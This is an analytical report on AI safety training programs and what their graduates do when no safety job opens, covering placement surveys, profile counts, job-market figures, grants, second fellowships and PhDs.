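# Where AI safety trainees go when no safety role opens

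## Training programs, safety roles and who counts as unplaced

AI safety is research, policy and practical work aimed at preventing severe harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse AI systems or the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says only a few thousand people work in the field. Dozens of training programs, many with philanthropic funding, now prepare newcomers for it, and each year they graduate more people than there are junior openings. Some graduates go straight into a safety job. Others take a second or third program, start a PhD, take a non-safety job at an AI company, move into security or government, found an organization, or leave the field.

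### From a first course to a full-time fellowship

A training program is any course, bootcamp or fellowship meant to prepare people for AI safety work. Trainees often take several in a row. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for people who want research jobs, orders the programs so that each one strengthens the next application.

Most people start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's courses are free and online, and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. According to its *About us* page, the organization began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, and has trained more than 10,000 people. Anyone can take a course this short out of curiosity, so that total is a poor guide to how many people want safety jobs.

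Skills bootcamps are the next step for people who want technical work. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches participants to build and train small language models, examine their internal workings, apply reinforcement learning (training by reward) and write tests of what a model can do. ARENA (2026) describes its intake as some way above entry level. Of the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates, and 8 had come from safety work or another fellowship.

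Part-time projects give people a first piece of research to show. AI Safety Camp (2025) offers a three-month online program in which participants form teams around projects that a project lead has proposed. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is also remote and lasts three months, pairs each participant with an experienced mentor. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Neither program pays its participants, who can keep a job or continue a degree while taking part.

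A fellowship in the fuller sense is a mentored, usually paid program that lasts several months and from which employers may hire directly. The best known in technical research is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. Fellows work full-time on a research project under a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. For the ten-week autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), roughly 80% of recent applications for an extension succeeded. Many fellows therefore don't need to find a job until a year or more after they start.

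GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, runs a comparable program in governance. Fellows spend three months working full-time on a research project of their choice and also attend seminars. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 74 participants that year, the most so far. Among AI companies, Anthropic has its own program, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

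### Safety, capabilities and product roles

A safety role is a job whose main stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI, through research, policy, security or support work. A capabilities role is a job whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. The clearest example is work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. A product role is a job building, selling or supporting AI products without directly advancing the underlying models, such as building a customer-service tool on top of an existing model.

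Under these definitions, a job's stated purpose makes it a safety role and its effect makes it a capabilities role, so one job can be both. This overlap is easiest to find at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, can make a model both safer and more capable in the same run. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the main model toward answers that score well. The model becomes safer if the raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a weapon, and it becomes a better programmer if they prefer code that works. MATS Research, the nonprofit behind the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research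 leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It describes production work at these companies in similar terms, saying that an engineer who reduces harmful outputs must do so without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Such an engineer could truthfully describe the job as improving either the model's safety or its capabilities.

Building evaluations raises the same difficulty. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester who finds that a model can break into a computer network gives its developer, or a government, grounds to add safeguards or hold back a release. But the team that trains the next model can use the same tasks as targets for improving it. The effect of a test depends largely on who uses it, and the person who wrote it may have no say in that.

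ARENA teaches both techniques. It acknowledges that the skills it teaches are useful for general AI development as well as safety, so it selects applicants partly on how likely they are to pursue safety.

The number of safety jobs also depends on how one defines a safety role. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyzed three years of postings that 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, had listed under AI safety and security. Of these, 645 were at AI companies, and nearly half of those called for information security skills. One Google posting was for a product manager for AI security. Protecting a powerful model from theft reduces a severe risk, so many of these jobs fit the definition of a safety role, but a trainee who had hoped to research how models form goals might not see them as the job they trained for.

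### How many graduates, how many openings

The most recent estimate of the number of graduates is in Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which uses material collected in late April. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from technical research programs in 2026. For governance and policy, where Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships, the best guess is in the mid-hundreds. Both figures are rough. Żurek doesn't break down the technical figure by program, and if it includes remote, part-time programs such as SPAR, which takes more than 200 people a round, a fair number of these graduates never left their job or degree. Anyone who completes two fellowships in a year may also be counted twice.

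Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek's then-unpublished research, but rates vary widely between programs. The *Roadmap* gives about 5% for MATS in summer 2026 and at most 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship in autumn 2025, which received more than 2,000 applications for 32 places. ARENA received 571 applications for its 2026 course and made 30 offers, or about 5%. SPAR's rates were higher. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten.

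People apply to several programs, and the same person can be rejected by many of them, so a 3% acceptance rate doesn't mean that 97% of interested people find no program. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of space doesn't explain every rejection.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers only eight safety organizations on a single day, June 17, 2026. Their public hiring feeds listed 69 openings, of which 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6%, or about four jobs, were open to early-career applicants.

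That 6% is best read as the share of postings visibly aimed at beginners, because it depends heavily on how postings were sorted. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains that a posting qualified if its title contained a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 postings gave a number of years. A plain "Research Engineer" posting that gave no number was not counted, even though a recent graduate might apply and get the job. Roughly half of the postings had neither an entry-level marker nor a senior title. The rule can also overcount, because an opening for a "fellow" may be more training.

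The sample also has gaps. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that one company, Goodfire, supplied 24 of the 69 openings, and that Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research were still missing. The count also leaves out jobs that employers fill through their networks. But early-career jobs were also scarce outside these eight organizations. Anthropic's own board, which the project kept separate because most of its jobs are not safety work, had a nearly identical early-career share. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) also found few entry-level jobs on a much broader board, and advised beginners to build career capital first, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. It found relatively few senior postings too, which doesn't match the 46%, but the two analyses drew on different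 employers.

The 69 openings and 2,000 graduates aren't directly comparable, since the openings were counted on a single day and the graduates over a year. Żurek's job-board data allow a fairer comparison. The 3,654 postings came from 540 organizations over three years, an average of about 1,200 a year across all levels of seniority. About 43% of them, or a little over 500 a year, called for research skills, which are what technical fellowships mainly teach. The real number of research jobs could be much higher, because some postings cover several hires and some jobs never reach the board, and the average may hide growth in the latest year. Even doubling the estimate would give about 1,000 research openings for 2,000 or more new technical fellows, who would be competing with each other, earlier graduates and experienced people from outside.

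The MATS Research interviews suggest why employers short of staff mostly don't hire these graduates and train them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, and there are too few senior researchers, so an organization with enough money to hire a beginner may still have nobody to supervise one. Organizations look for people who can choose a sensible problem and work on it alone. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, managers put most weight on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague whose judgment they trust. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months, although some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance. AI coding tools also favor experienced engineers, who catch bad designs that the tools produce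 and junior engineers often accept. The organizations expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. MATS Research chose the organizations itself, held fewer interviews in governance than in technical research, and describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions. Its account of supervision is still specific enough to explain why organizations report a talent shortage while turning trained people away.

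### Who counts as unplaced

An unplaced trainee is someone who finished a training program, wanted a safety role and did not get one within the period considered. Who counts as unplaced depends heavily on the length of that period, which varies by program. BlueDot looks at what its graduates are doing after six months. TARA (2026), a 14-week part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region that uses ARENA's curriculum, allows a year and counts either a job or a further fellowship as a success. Under the definition above, someone in a further fellowship is unplaced because they are still in training.

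On the last day of ARENA's latest cohort, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs waiting, all secured before the course began. Another six were in at least one hiring process, eight were applying, and five planned to apply later. The remaining participant was heading for work in the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. Nineteen people therefore wanted a safety role but did not yet have one. The day a course ends is too early to call that a failure, and the number still looking a year later would be much more informative.

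To count as unplaced, a trainee must also have wanted a safety role. The term covers someone who leaves after forty rejections, but not someone who leaves after discovering that safety research doesn't suit them, a discovery ARENA regards as a useful result. Both may give former classmates the same explanation for leaving.

Discussions of wasted talent tend to treat three groups of people as one. Rejected applicants are by far the largest group. ARENA alone turned down more than 500 people for one course. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which examined rejection letters from more than twenty organizations, divides these applicants into near misses, people who need more skills, people who applied to the wrong track and long shots, plus a further group kept out by visas, money or timing. Almost all the letters told applicants to apply again. Some become discouraged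 and give up on the field, which may well be a serious loss. But this is mainly a matter of admissions, and rejected applicants count as unplaced trainees only if they have already finished another program.

Unplaced trainees include graduates who are still applying for safety roles, often while doing other paid work, and graduates who wanted a safety role, did not find one and have settled into other work. The two groups are hard to tell apart from the outside. A former fellow who now writes software for a bank may still apply for safety roles every month or may have stopped two years ago, and their online profile will look the same in either case.

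## What alumni surveys and profile counts show

Data on what trainees do after a program come from alumni surveys and from searches of public profiles. For selective fellowships, these sources usually show about 80% of alumni working in AI safety, compared with 36% for one large introductory course. Most of the figures come from the programs themselves, which have applicants and donors to attract. The figures are also least reliable for trainees who did not find safety roles, because they have less reason than their former classmates to answer a survey or list a fellowship on their profile.

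### Surveys, and the people who did not reply

The most detailed survey covers the first four MATS programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. In early and mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of these programs about their careers, and 72 (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research without an employer. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

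The two alignment groups together make up 78% of respondents, or 56 people. That figure is vulnerable to response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. If the 72 respondents were 46% of those asked, MATS asked about 157 people, and about 85 did not reply. The share among all 157 depends on what those 85 were doing.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not reply | In alignment work | Share of all 157 |
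|---|---|---|
| None was in alignment work | 56 | 36% |
| They were half as likely as respondents to be in it | 89 | 57% |
| They were as likely as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All of them were in alignment work | 141 | 90% |

Without an assumption about the people who didn't respond, the survey shows only that the share was between 36% and 90%, though both ends are unlikely. Someone who has given up on the field will probably ignore a questionnaire from a program they attended two years ago, so the true figure seems more likely to be somewhat below 78% than above it. A smaller error in the other direction comes from the two categories, which cover alignment and control but not policy. Some respondents planned careers in government or AI governance, and anyone already in such a job may have been in a safety role without being counted in the 78%.

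A smaller follow-up shows more about people who struggled. Between April and July 2024, 36 MATS fellows took a four-month extension to continue their research. About five months after it ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Because the other 18 are missing from the data, the share of all 36 in full-time safety work could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%.

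MATS had also asked fellows about their plans as the extension ended, and 16 answered, which let it compare some fellows' plans with what they ended up doing. Most had aimed for a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding, and at least one of them was unemployed. One fellow did join a frontier company in a technical job outside safety, though it is unclear whether that was a second choice. Plans to start or continue a PhD worked out more often. The numbers are tiny, but MATS had selected these fellows twice, once for the program and again for the extension, and many still did not get the job they had hoped for.

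MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The published analysis uses 106 of them, and according to it, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The employment table is a worse problem, because its percentages, converted to headcounts, place 101 of the 106 at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier company, so at least 81 would have to be at both. Someone on Anthropic's safety team might count as both, but that can't explain the figure for the most recent group. The table lists all 18 respondents from the extension of the eighth program at frontier companies, although that program ran in the summer of 2025, just as the survey was going out.

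The text around the table doesn't match it either. It gives the share at safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, but the share calculated from the table is 95%. It also ranks better skills below professional connections among the benefits of MATS, while the accompanying tally ranks skills first. A mistake in coding the answers seems the most likely explanation, and none of the survey's employment figures is safe to use.

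### Counts from public profiles

Looking people up online can show what alumni are doing even if they don't answer a survey. BlueDot Impact searched for the LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts of the 342 people it accepted onto its 2022 AI alignment course, and added information from a January 2024 alumni survey. It counted 123 people, or 36%, in roughly full-time safety work, up from 18 when the course began. The percentage is of all 342 people, so anyone with no online presence and no survey answer counts as outside the field. This makes the figure harder to inflate than a survey result, although BlueDot itself judged whose work had a safety motive.

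The organizers of AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to assess the program's impact, and Arb used both methods. Of the 24 past participants who answered its survey, about a tenth of the total, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. To correct for response bias, Arb also traced 101 participants from three earlier camps through their publications. Fewer than half had published anything on AI or AI safety. Twenty-one had first published on these subjects after the camp, not counting their camp project and work that followed from it.

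Arb then asked how many of the 21 would not have entered the field without the camp. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the share would fall to 1.6%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%.

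Publications are a crude measure of a career. They miss engineers, policy staff and anyone whose employer keeps research private, and a paper on AI may have nothing to do with safety. Still, BlueDot's figures suggest a similar conclusion. Of the 105 people who had moved into safety work since starting its course, 85 already wanted to when they applied. The other 20, or 6% of everyone on the course, had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would otherwise be doing something else. BlueDot argues that it also helped the 85 enter the field sooner or do better work, which is plausible but much harder to check.

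The difference between getting a job and getting one through the program is just as clear at ARENA. Participants in its June 2026 course had lined up six safety jobs before it began, so those jobs can't be attributed to the course. Two of the six participants then in hiring processes are better evidence of an effect, because ARENA says those openings came from being at the course and its London office.

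In a 2025 call for applications, MATS gave its best-known figure, that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The cut-off left out people who had only just finished. In its call for summer 2026, MATS dropped the cut-off and wrote that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". About three quarters of fellows continue into the funded extension, so the later figure could include people MATS was still paying. The 80% figure looks like a profile count, but MATS doesn't explain in either post who was counted or how.

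After the 2024 survey, MATS staff said they were researching where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% figure came from that research, non-response would be much less of a concern. An 80% share of the 157 alumni in the 2024 survey would require about 70 of the 85 non-respondents to have been in safety work. That is possible under a broader definition that includes policy and security, but others can't check it unless MATS publishes the count.

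Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest count, covering 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs. Clay chose late-stage fellowships, whose fellows might be expected to go straight into a job. About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay produced the figure quickly and describes it as directional. AI tools extracted the data, and Clay used personal judgment to decide who qualified, with no formal definition of safety work, as Clay confirmed when surprised readers asked for one.

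The LinkedIn count is also biased because it covers only people who list the fellowship, and someone who has left the field has less reason to list it than someone at a safety nonprofit. The 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows MATS reports. Including current fellows also raises the share working in safety, though probably not by much. If a tenth of the profiles belonged to current fellows and all of them counted as working in safety, the share among the rest would be 78%.

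Clay took some reassurance from MATS having arrived at a similar number. But the agreement is weaker support than it first appears, because MATS supplied a third of the profiles and its own figure may come from the same kind of public information. The readers' surprise was also reasonable, since MATS is among the most selective of the nine and should do better than the average.

### Independent researchers and other borderline cases

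Much of the apparent success comes from counting independent research as a placement. The 78% in MATS's 2024 survey includes 21 independent researchers. Without them, the share of respondents in alignment jobs is 49%, and the range allowing for non-response becomes 22% to 76%.

Some independent researchers have a grant, a collaborator and a project they prefer to any job on offer, while others are doing independent work until they find a job. Of the 18 people in the follow-up of the 2024 extension, six were independent researchers, and several were continuing their own research while they looked for a permanent position. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had been applying for safety positions "for years now" and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. If a safety role means a job, trainees who are still looking for one count as unplaced, even if they do alignment research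 every day.

Academic work is also hard to classify. One of the alumni MATS gives as an example is a postdoctoral researcher who works on other topics and thinks about alignment in their spare time. A doctoral student who has turned a MATS project into a thesis has a stronger claim to be counted as working on safety. Clay had to make hundreds of such decisions from job titles and short descriptions, and someone stricter could have reached a noticeably lower figure from the same information.

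The distinction between safety and capabilities is no firmer. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, says that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also made models useful enough to attract far more investment. Few people would classify every alignment researcher as a capabilities worker for that reason. But when a program's director holds this view, the program's counts of "safety" and "capabilities" jobs must be based on something other than the work's effect, such as team names or what alumni say they are trying to do.

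The 80% is also a poor guide to other programs. MATS and the other fellowships in Clay's count select a few people from a large pool, and many of them might have found safety jobs anyway. BlueDot's 36% is closer to what one might expect after a large introductory course, but even that group had applied for a course in a field that was still obscure in 2022. Neither number fits remote part-time programs such as SPAR well. MATS's figure with the cut-off covers people who finished by the end of 2024, so it is a weak guide to how 2026 graduates will fare.

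### How many work on capabilities

Estimates of the share of trainees who end up in capabilities work range from 1.4% to about 10%. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts.

MATS originally reported that 7% of alumni in its 2024 survey, or five people, were working on AI capabilities. It then found that two of the five had not completed the program within the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three had first replied in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data it used for its statistics. Excluding all four left one person among 72, or 1.4%. Restoring the two late replies gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because other alumni had also replied late, and it would be unfair to add only those in capabilities work. The objection is sound, but the 1.4% figure omits two alumni who reported working on capabilities, and with only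 72 respondents, one person changes the result by more than a percentage point.

The three people's job descriptions add to the uncertainty. MATS lists one as working on pretraining at Anthropic, one as working on "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and one as working at an incubator on startups meant to improve AI safety. The incubator job doesn't look like a capabilities role, although the person doing it chose that label. Some people on safety teams at frontier companies also ticked both boxes.

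Clay's 4.5%, or about 30 people, is an estimate, given in reply to a reader, of those who work at frontier companies but are not explicitly on a safety team. It would include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, but miss a researcher training large models at a startup that Clay did not class as a frontier company. Because the figure depends more on where people work than on what they do, the share in capabilities roles could be higher or lower.

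The highest estimate depends on a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. The ratio comes from a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and many other programs. The commenter refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni" and attributes the ratio to MATS data that track the same people's careers over time. The comment gives no number of people, no date and no definition of a capabilities role. If 80% of alumni are in safety and the ratio is 8:1, then 10% are in capabilities and 10% are doing something else. But the ratio covers people employed in each kind of role, which may exclude independent researchers. If it does, and the 49% in alignment jobs from the 2024 survey is used instead of 80%, the capabilities share would be about 6%.

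| Estimate | People | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1 of 72 | Respondents to MATS's 2024 survey who chose "AI capabilities" |
| 4.1% | 3 of 74 | The same survey with two late replies added |
| 4.5% | about 30 of 647 | Fellows in Clay's profiles who work at frontier companies but not explicitly on safety teams |
| 5.6% | 1 of 18 | Fellows in MATS's extension follow-up with a technical job outside safety at a frontier company |
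| 6% to 10% | not given | MATS alumni in capabilities roles, derived from the 8:1 ratio |

The 8:1 ratio probably deserves more weight than the 1.4%, although it is poorly documented. Someone speaking for MATS would have good reason to cite the published survey, in which people in alignment jobs outnumber those in capabilities by 35 to 1, but instead gave a ratio less than a quarter as favorable. Data that follow alumni over several years should also include people who moved into capabilities work after their first job, and may include some who ignored the survey. An estimate of 5% to 10% in capabilities work seems fair for MATS alumni. For the other fellowships, Clay's estimate is the only one available.

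These shares are small compared with the 80% in safety work, but they are much larger among people who did not end up in safety. If 80% of MATS alumni work in safety and 10% in capabilities, half of those outside safety work on capabilities. By Clay's figures, roughly 130 fellows were outside safety, and about 30 of them, or a little under a quarter, were at frontier companies. Whether 8:1 is a good ratio of safety to capabilities workers is a separate question that depends on how much each kind of worker contributes.

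### What happened to the rest

That leaves about 100 people in Clay's data who worked neither in safety nor at a frontier company, and Clay gives no breakdown of where they went. The other datasets have the same gap. BlueDot found 219 people from its 2022 course who were not in full-time safety work. Arb suggested future research into why some participants never entered the field, whether from lack of interest or funding.

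The published figures also don't show how many of these people had looked for a safety role. MATS came close in its 2024 survey, where 54% of respondents had applied for a job and advanced past the first round of interviews. The remaining 46% must include both people who never applied and people who applied many times without getting that far, and a study of unplaced trainees would need to separate the two. BlueDot came closer still, because it had asked everyone about their career plans before the course. It used the answers to divide the 105 people who entered the field into those who had wanted to and those who had not. Dividing the 219 in the same way would have given a first estimate of how many people wanted a safety career and did not have one two years later.

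Surveys of people already in the field can't show what happened to trainees who never found a role in it. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had shaped their careers, and 60% named a program or organization that its team funded among their four main influences. But it had chosen people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Someone who was influenced just as strongly by the same programs, but went back to accounting after a year of applying for jobs, was unlikely to be surveyed.

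A useful record would need each trainee's plans on the last day of the program, the safety roles they applied for, and a check on everyone a year or two later, including those who don't reply to surveys. MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension, which reached 18 people, comes closest.

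## Further fellowships, independent research and machine learning PhDs

A trainee without a safety role can stay near the field by taking another fellowship, doing independent research on a grant, or starting a PhD in machine learning. Each option pays something and lets the trainee keep applying for jobs. They differ most in how long the money lasts: about three months for a fellowship, often six months for a grant, and three to seven years for a PhD.

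### A second fellowship

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay's count of LinkedIn profiles, covers 647 people. Of these, 80 had done another fellowship before the one they were counted for, and 72 did another afterwards. The shares vary a good deal between programs.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
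| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. A reader replied that a fellowship amounts to money and mentorship for a career change. That change might take one person three months and another six, and some people will never make it.

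The reply is convincing for ERA, a research fellowship that seems to serve as a feeder for others. Twice as many of its fellows went on to another fellowship as had come from one, and 13 people moved directly between ERA and GovAI. For an ERA fellow who goes on to another fellowship, the second is a step up. The reply is less convincing for someone who takes a second program at the same level because no employer made an offer after the first. Clay's figures don't separate these two cases, or show whether people with two fellowships get jobs more often than people with one.

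The 11.1% also understates how long people stay in training. Some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship, so they had not had a chance to start another. The low figure for MATS presumably leaves out the program's own extension, which most fellows take.

A second three-month fellowship takes longer than three months once the wait before it is counted. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS program closed on September 6, 2026, and the program runs from January 19 to April 10. Someone who finished a summer fellowship at the end of August and won a place in the winter program would finish it more than seven months later, with no stipend for over half of that time.

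Fellowships pay well, but only temporarily. MATS is offering winter fellows $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn, and $7,680 a month during the extension. Smaller programs pay less. Pivotal Research, for example, offered £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks in London in early 2026, with meals and help with accommodation.

Even MATS, the best-known fellowship, has a sizable minority of alumni without a safety role. It now reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, down from 80% of those who graduated before 2025. The drop could be because the newest alumni have had less time to look for work, or because the job market has tightened.

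### Living on grants

Independent research is a form of self-employment. The researcher chooses a project, asks a funder to pay for some months of work, and applies again when the money runs out. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an older guide by someone for whom this worked well, describes an income of about $90,000 a year from grants. Each application took a day to write, and funders answered in about a month.

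An application to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* now takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. Applicants supply work samples, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how their plan could reduce catastrophic risks from AI or biological threats. Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. Recipients must work full-time on the transition, send weekly updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. The grant is not a salary, and recipients must work out their own tax.

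BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million through 84 of these grants, an average of about $63,000. That is enough for most people to live on for a year, but 84 grants could support only a small fraction of the 2,000 or more fellows expected to finish technical programs in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* also describes 1,359 Rapid Grants, which average about $3,200, so most would pay for a small project or a few weeks of living costs.

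Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is broader, covering degrees, unpaid internships and periods of independent study, with examples lasting three to six months. Coefficient Giving aims to reply within six weeks. It accepts applicants from any country, whereas BlueDot can't send money to China, India or about twenty other places.

For years, small grants to individuals usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million from 2017 onward. One of its guest managers said it commonly offered about six months of funding at 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry, with a higher percentage for people on low pay. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) listed a six-month grant of $40,000 to Logan Smith, who was building language-model tools for alignment research.

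The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers had moved into the area and that the fund's managers wanted to do other work. The managers passed most pending applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors choose grants together. It expects to hold a round about every three months. EA Funds, which housed the old fund, has started a Transformative AI Fund that also accepts individuals. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, but it began with only about $1 million. A trainee looking for money at the end of 2026 has several places to apply, but most are too new to have a record of renewing grants.

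Renewal is the main weakness of this path. When MATS surveyed fellows at the end of its 2024 extension, most of those considering independent research were worried about its stability. Isolation is the other recurring complaint. In MATS's alumni survey that year, one researcher called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and credited the people they had met at MATS with making it bearable, and 46% of respondents wanted more connections to collaborators. Isolation also affects the research, since a person working alone has nobody to point out that an idea is a dead end or that someone has already tried it.

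Location can make this worse. MATS found that almost half of the fellows in the 2024 extension worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. London was easier than Berkeley for many foreigners because they could get a visa for up to six months of independent research there, while the United States generally limited visits to three months.

Nobody has published the share of independent researchers who later get a safety job. The nearest figure comes from someone who looked up about 18 past recipients of early-career grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. At least 14 (78%) were doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, other catastrophic risks or effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the funding. The search took about 20 minutes, and people living on another grant could count as doing relevant work. A reader also pointed out that grant winners are the most persistent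 and accomplished applicants. The figure is encouraging for people who already have a grant, but it is weak evidence of how anyone else will fare.

Individual cases show that a grant can lead to a job. The ARM Fund lists a $52,000 grant for Arthur Conmy to study the inner workings of models with Neel Nanda for six months, and by June 2026 Conmy was working at Google DeepMind and speaking to ARENA's participants. Bryce Cai, a startup founder, received money from Coefficient Giving for three to six months of study, took an internship at the biosecurity organization SecureBio instead of following the original plan, and now works there full-time. Cai thinks the move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

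Besides money, one of the two had a well-known mentor and the other had an organization that could watch them work. Funders also tend to publicize their successes. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become a researcher, with grants covering only nine months. The author gave up after further applications failed.

A short grant works best as a trial or a bridge. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two funded months its author spent on a series of open problems, a week or two on each, to find out whether the work suited them. Someone can learn a lot from a trial like that and return to a previous career without losing much. By the third or fourth grant, the gap since their last ordinary job is much harder to explain to an employer outside the field.

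### The case for and against a PhD

A PhD provides several years of funding, which avoids the problem of renewal. It also provides a supervisor, time to publish and, for many foreigners, a visa. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, which is aimed partly at people who have just finished a program such as MATS, argues that a PhD is often better than independent research for these reasons, and a good place to work out a plan. A reader of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for anyone who doesn't already have one.

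A PhD may also teach the independence that managers in the MATS Research interviews wanted. Doctoral students spend years testing ideas, most of which fail, and get better at telling which are worth pursuing. Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that this is better training for leading research than the alternatives.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German program, argues that most academic safety papers have no practical effect, because academics can't see which problems matter inside AI companies and choose topics that will get published. Students often work alone, meet a busy supervisor once a week and wait months to learn whether a project has succeeded. Some have little freedom because a professor hired them for a project that already had a grant. The author was unhappy and unproductive, and believes PhDs are bad for many people's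 mental health.

Computing power is another constraint, though its importance depends on the topic. Academics usually can't train the largest models or look inside the most advanced private ones, but they can test ideas on models with around 7 billion parameters, build benchmarks and study how small models work. The same author calls access to computing a medium-sized problem, but reports having dropped many ideas for lack of it. Outside funding can help. The *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* offers students who work on cooperation between AI systems a computing budget and, where possible, early access to new models. Coefficient Giving will consider supporting students whose university funding restricts their research or requires them to teach.

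Funders disagree about whether a machine learning PhD is worth funding. Coefficient Giving says it might support, for example, an undergraduate who wants one in order to work on safety. BlueDot generally won't fund one because it doesn't consider a PhD the most direct route for most people.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even those who argue against a PhD accept that it may be the best option for someone who has tried and failed to join a safety organization. That person may also add more to the field as a student than as an employee, because they would be harder to replace. A safety organization would probably have hired another committed candidate, while the university might have given the place to someone with no interest in safety. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* likewise treats it as a mistake to start a PhD without first checking for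 direct openings, which unplaced trainees have already done.

### Short forecasts

The strongest objection to a PhD today is that it may end too late. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* describes three scenarios, ranging from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A student who starts in September 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034, after the crucial period in the earliest scenario but in good time for the latest. Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date, because a new graduate has far less influence now than a senior official.

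Readers of Gleave's essay disagreed about whether a PhD takes too long if transformative AI could come soon. One thought that nobody who expects it within ten years should wait five years to begin research, because the AI might arrive in one. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every future, so a PhD can be worthwhile if it improves later work enough.

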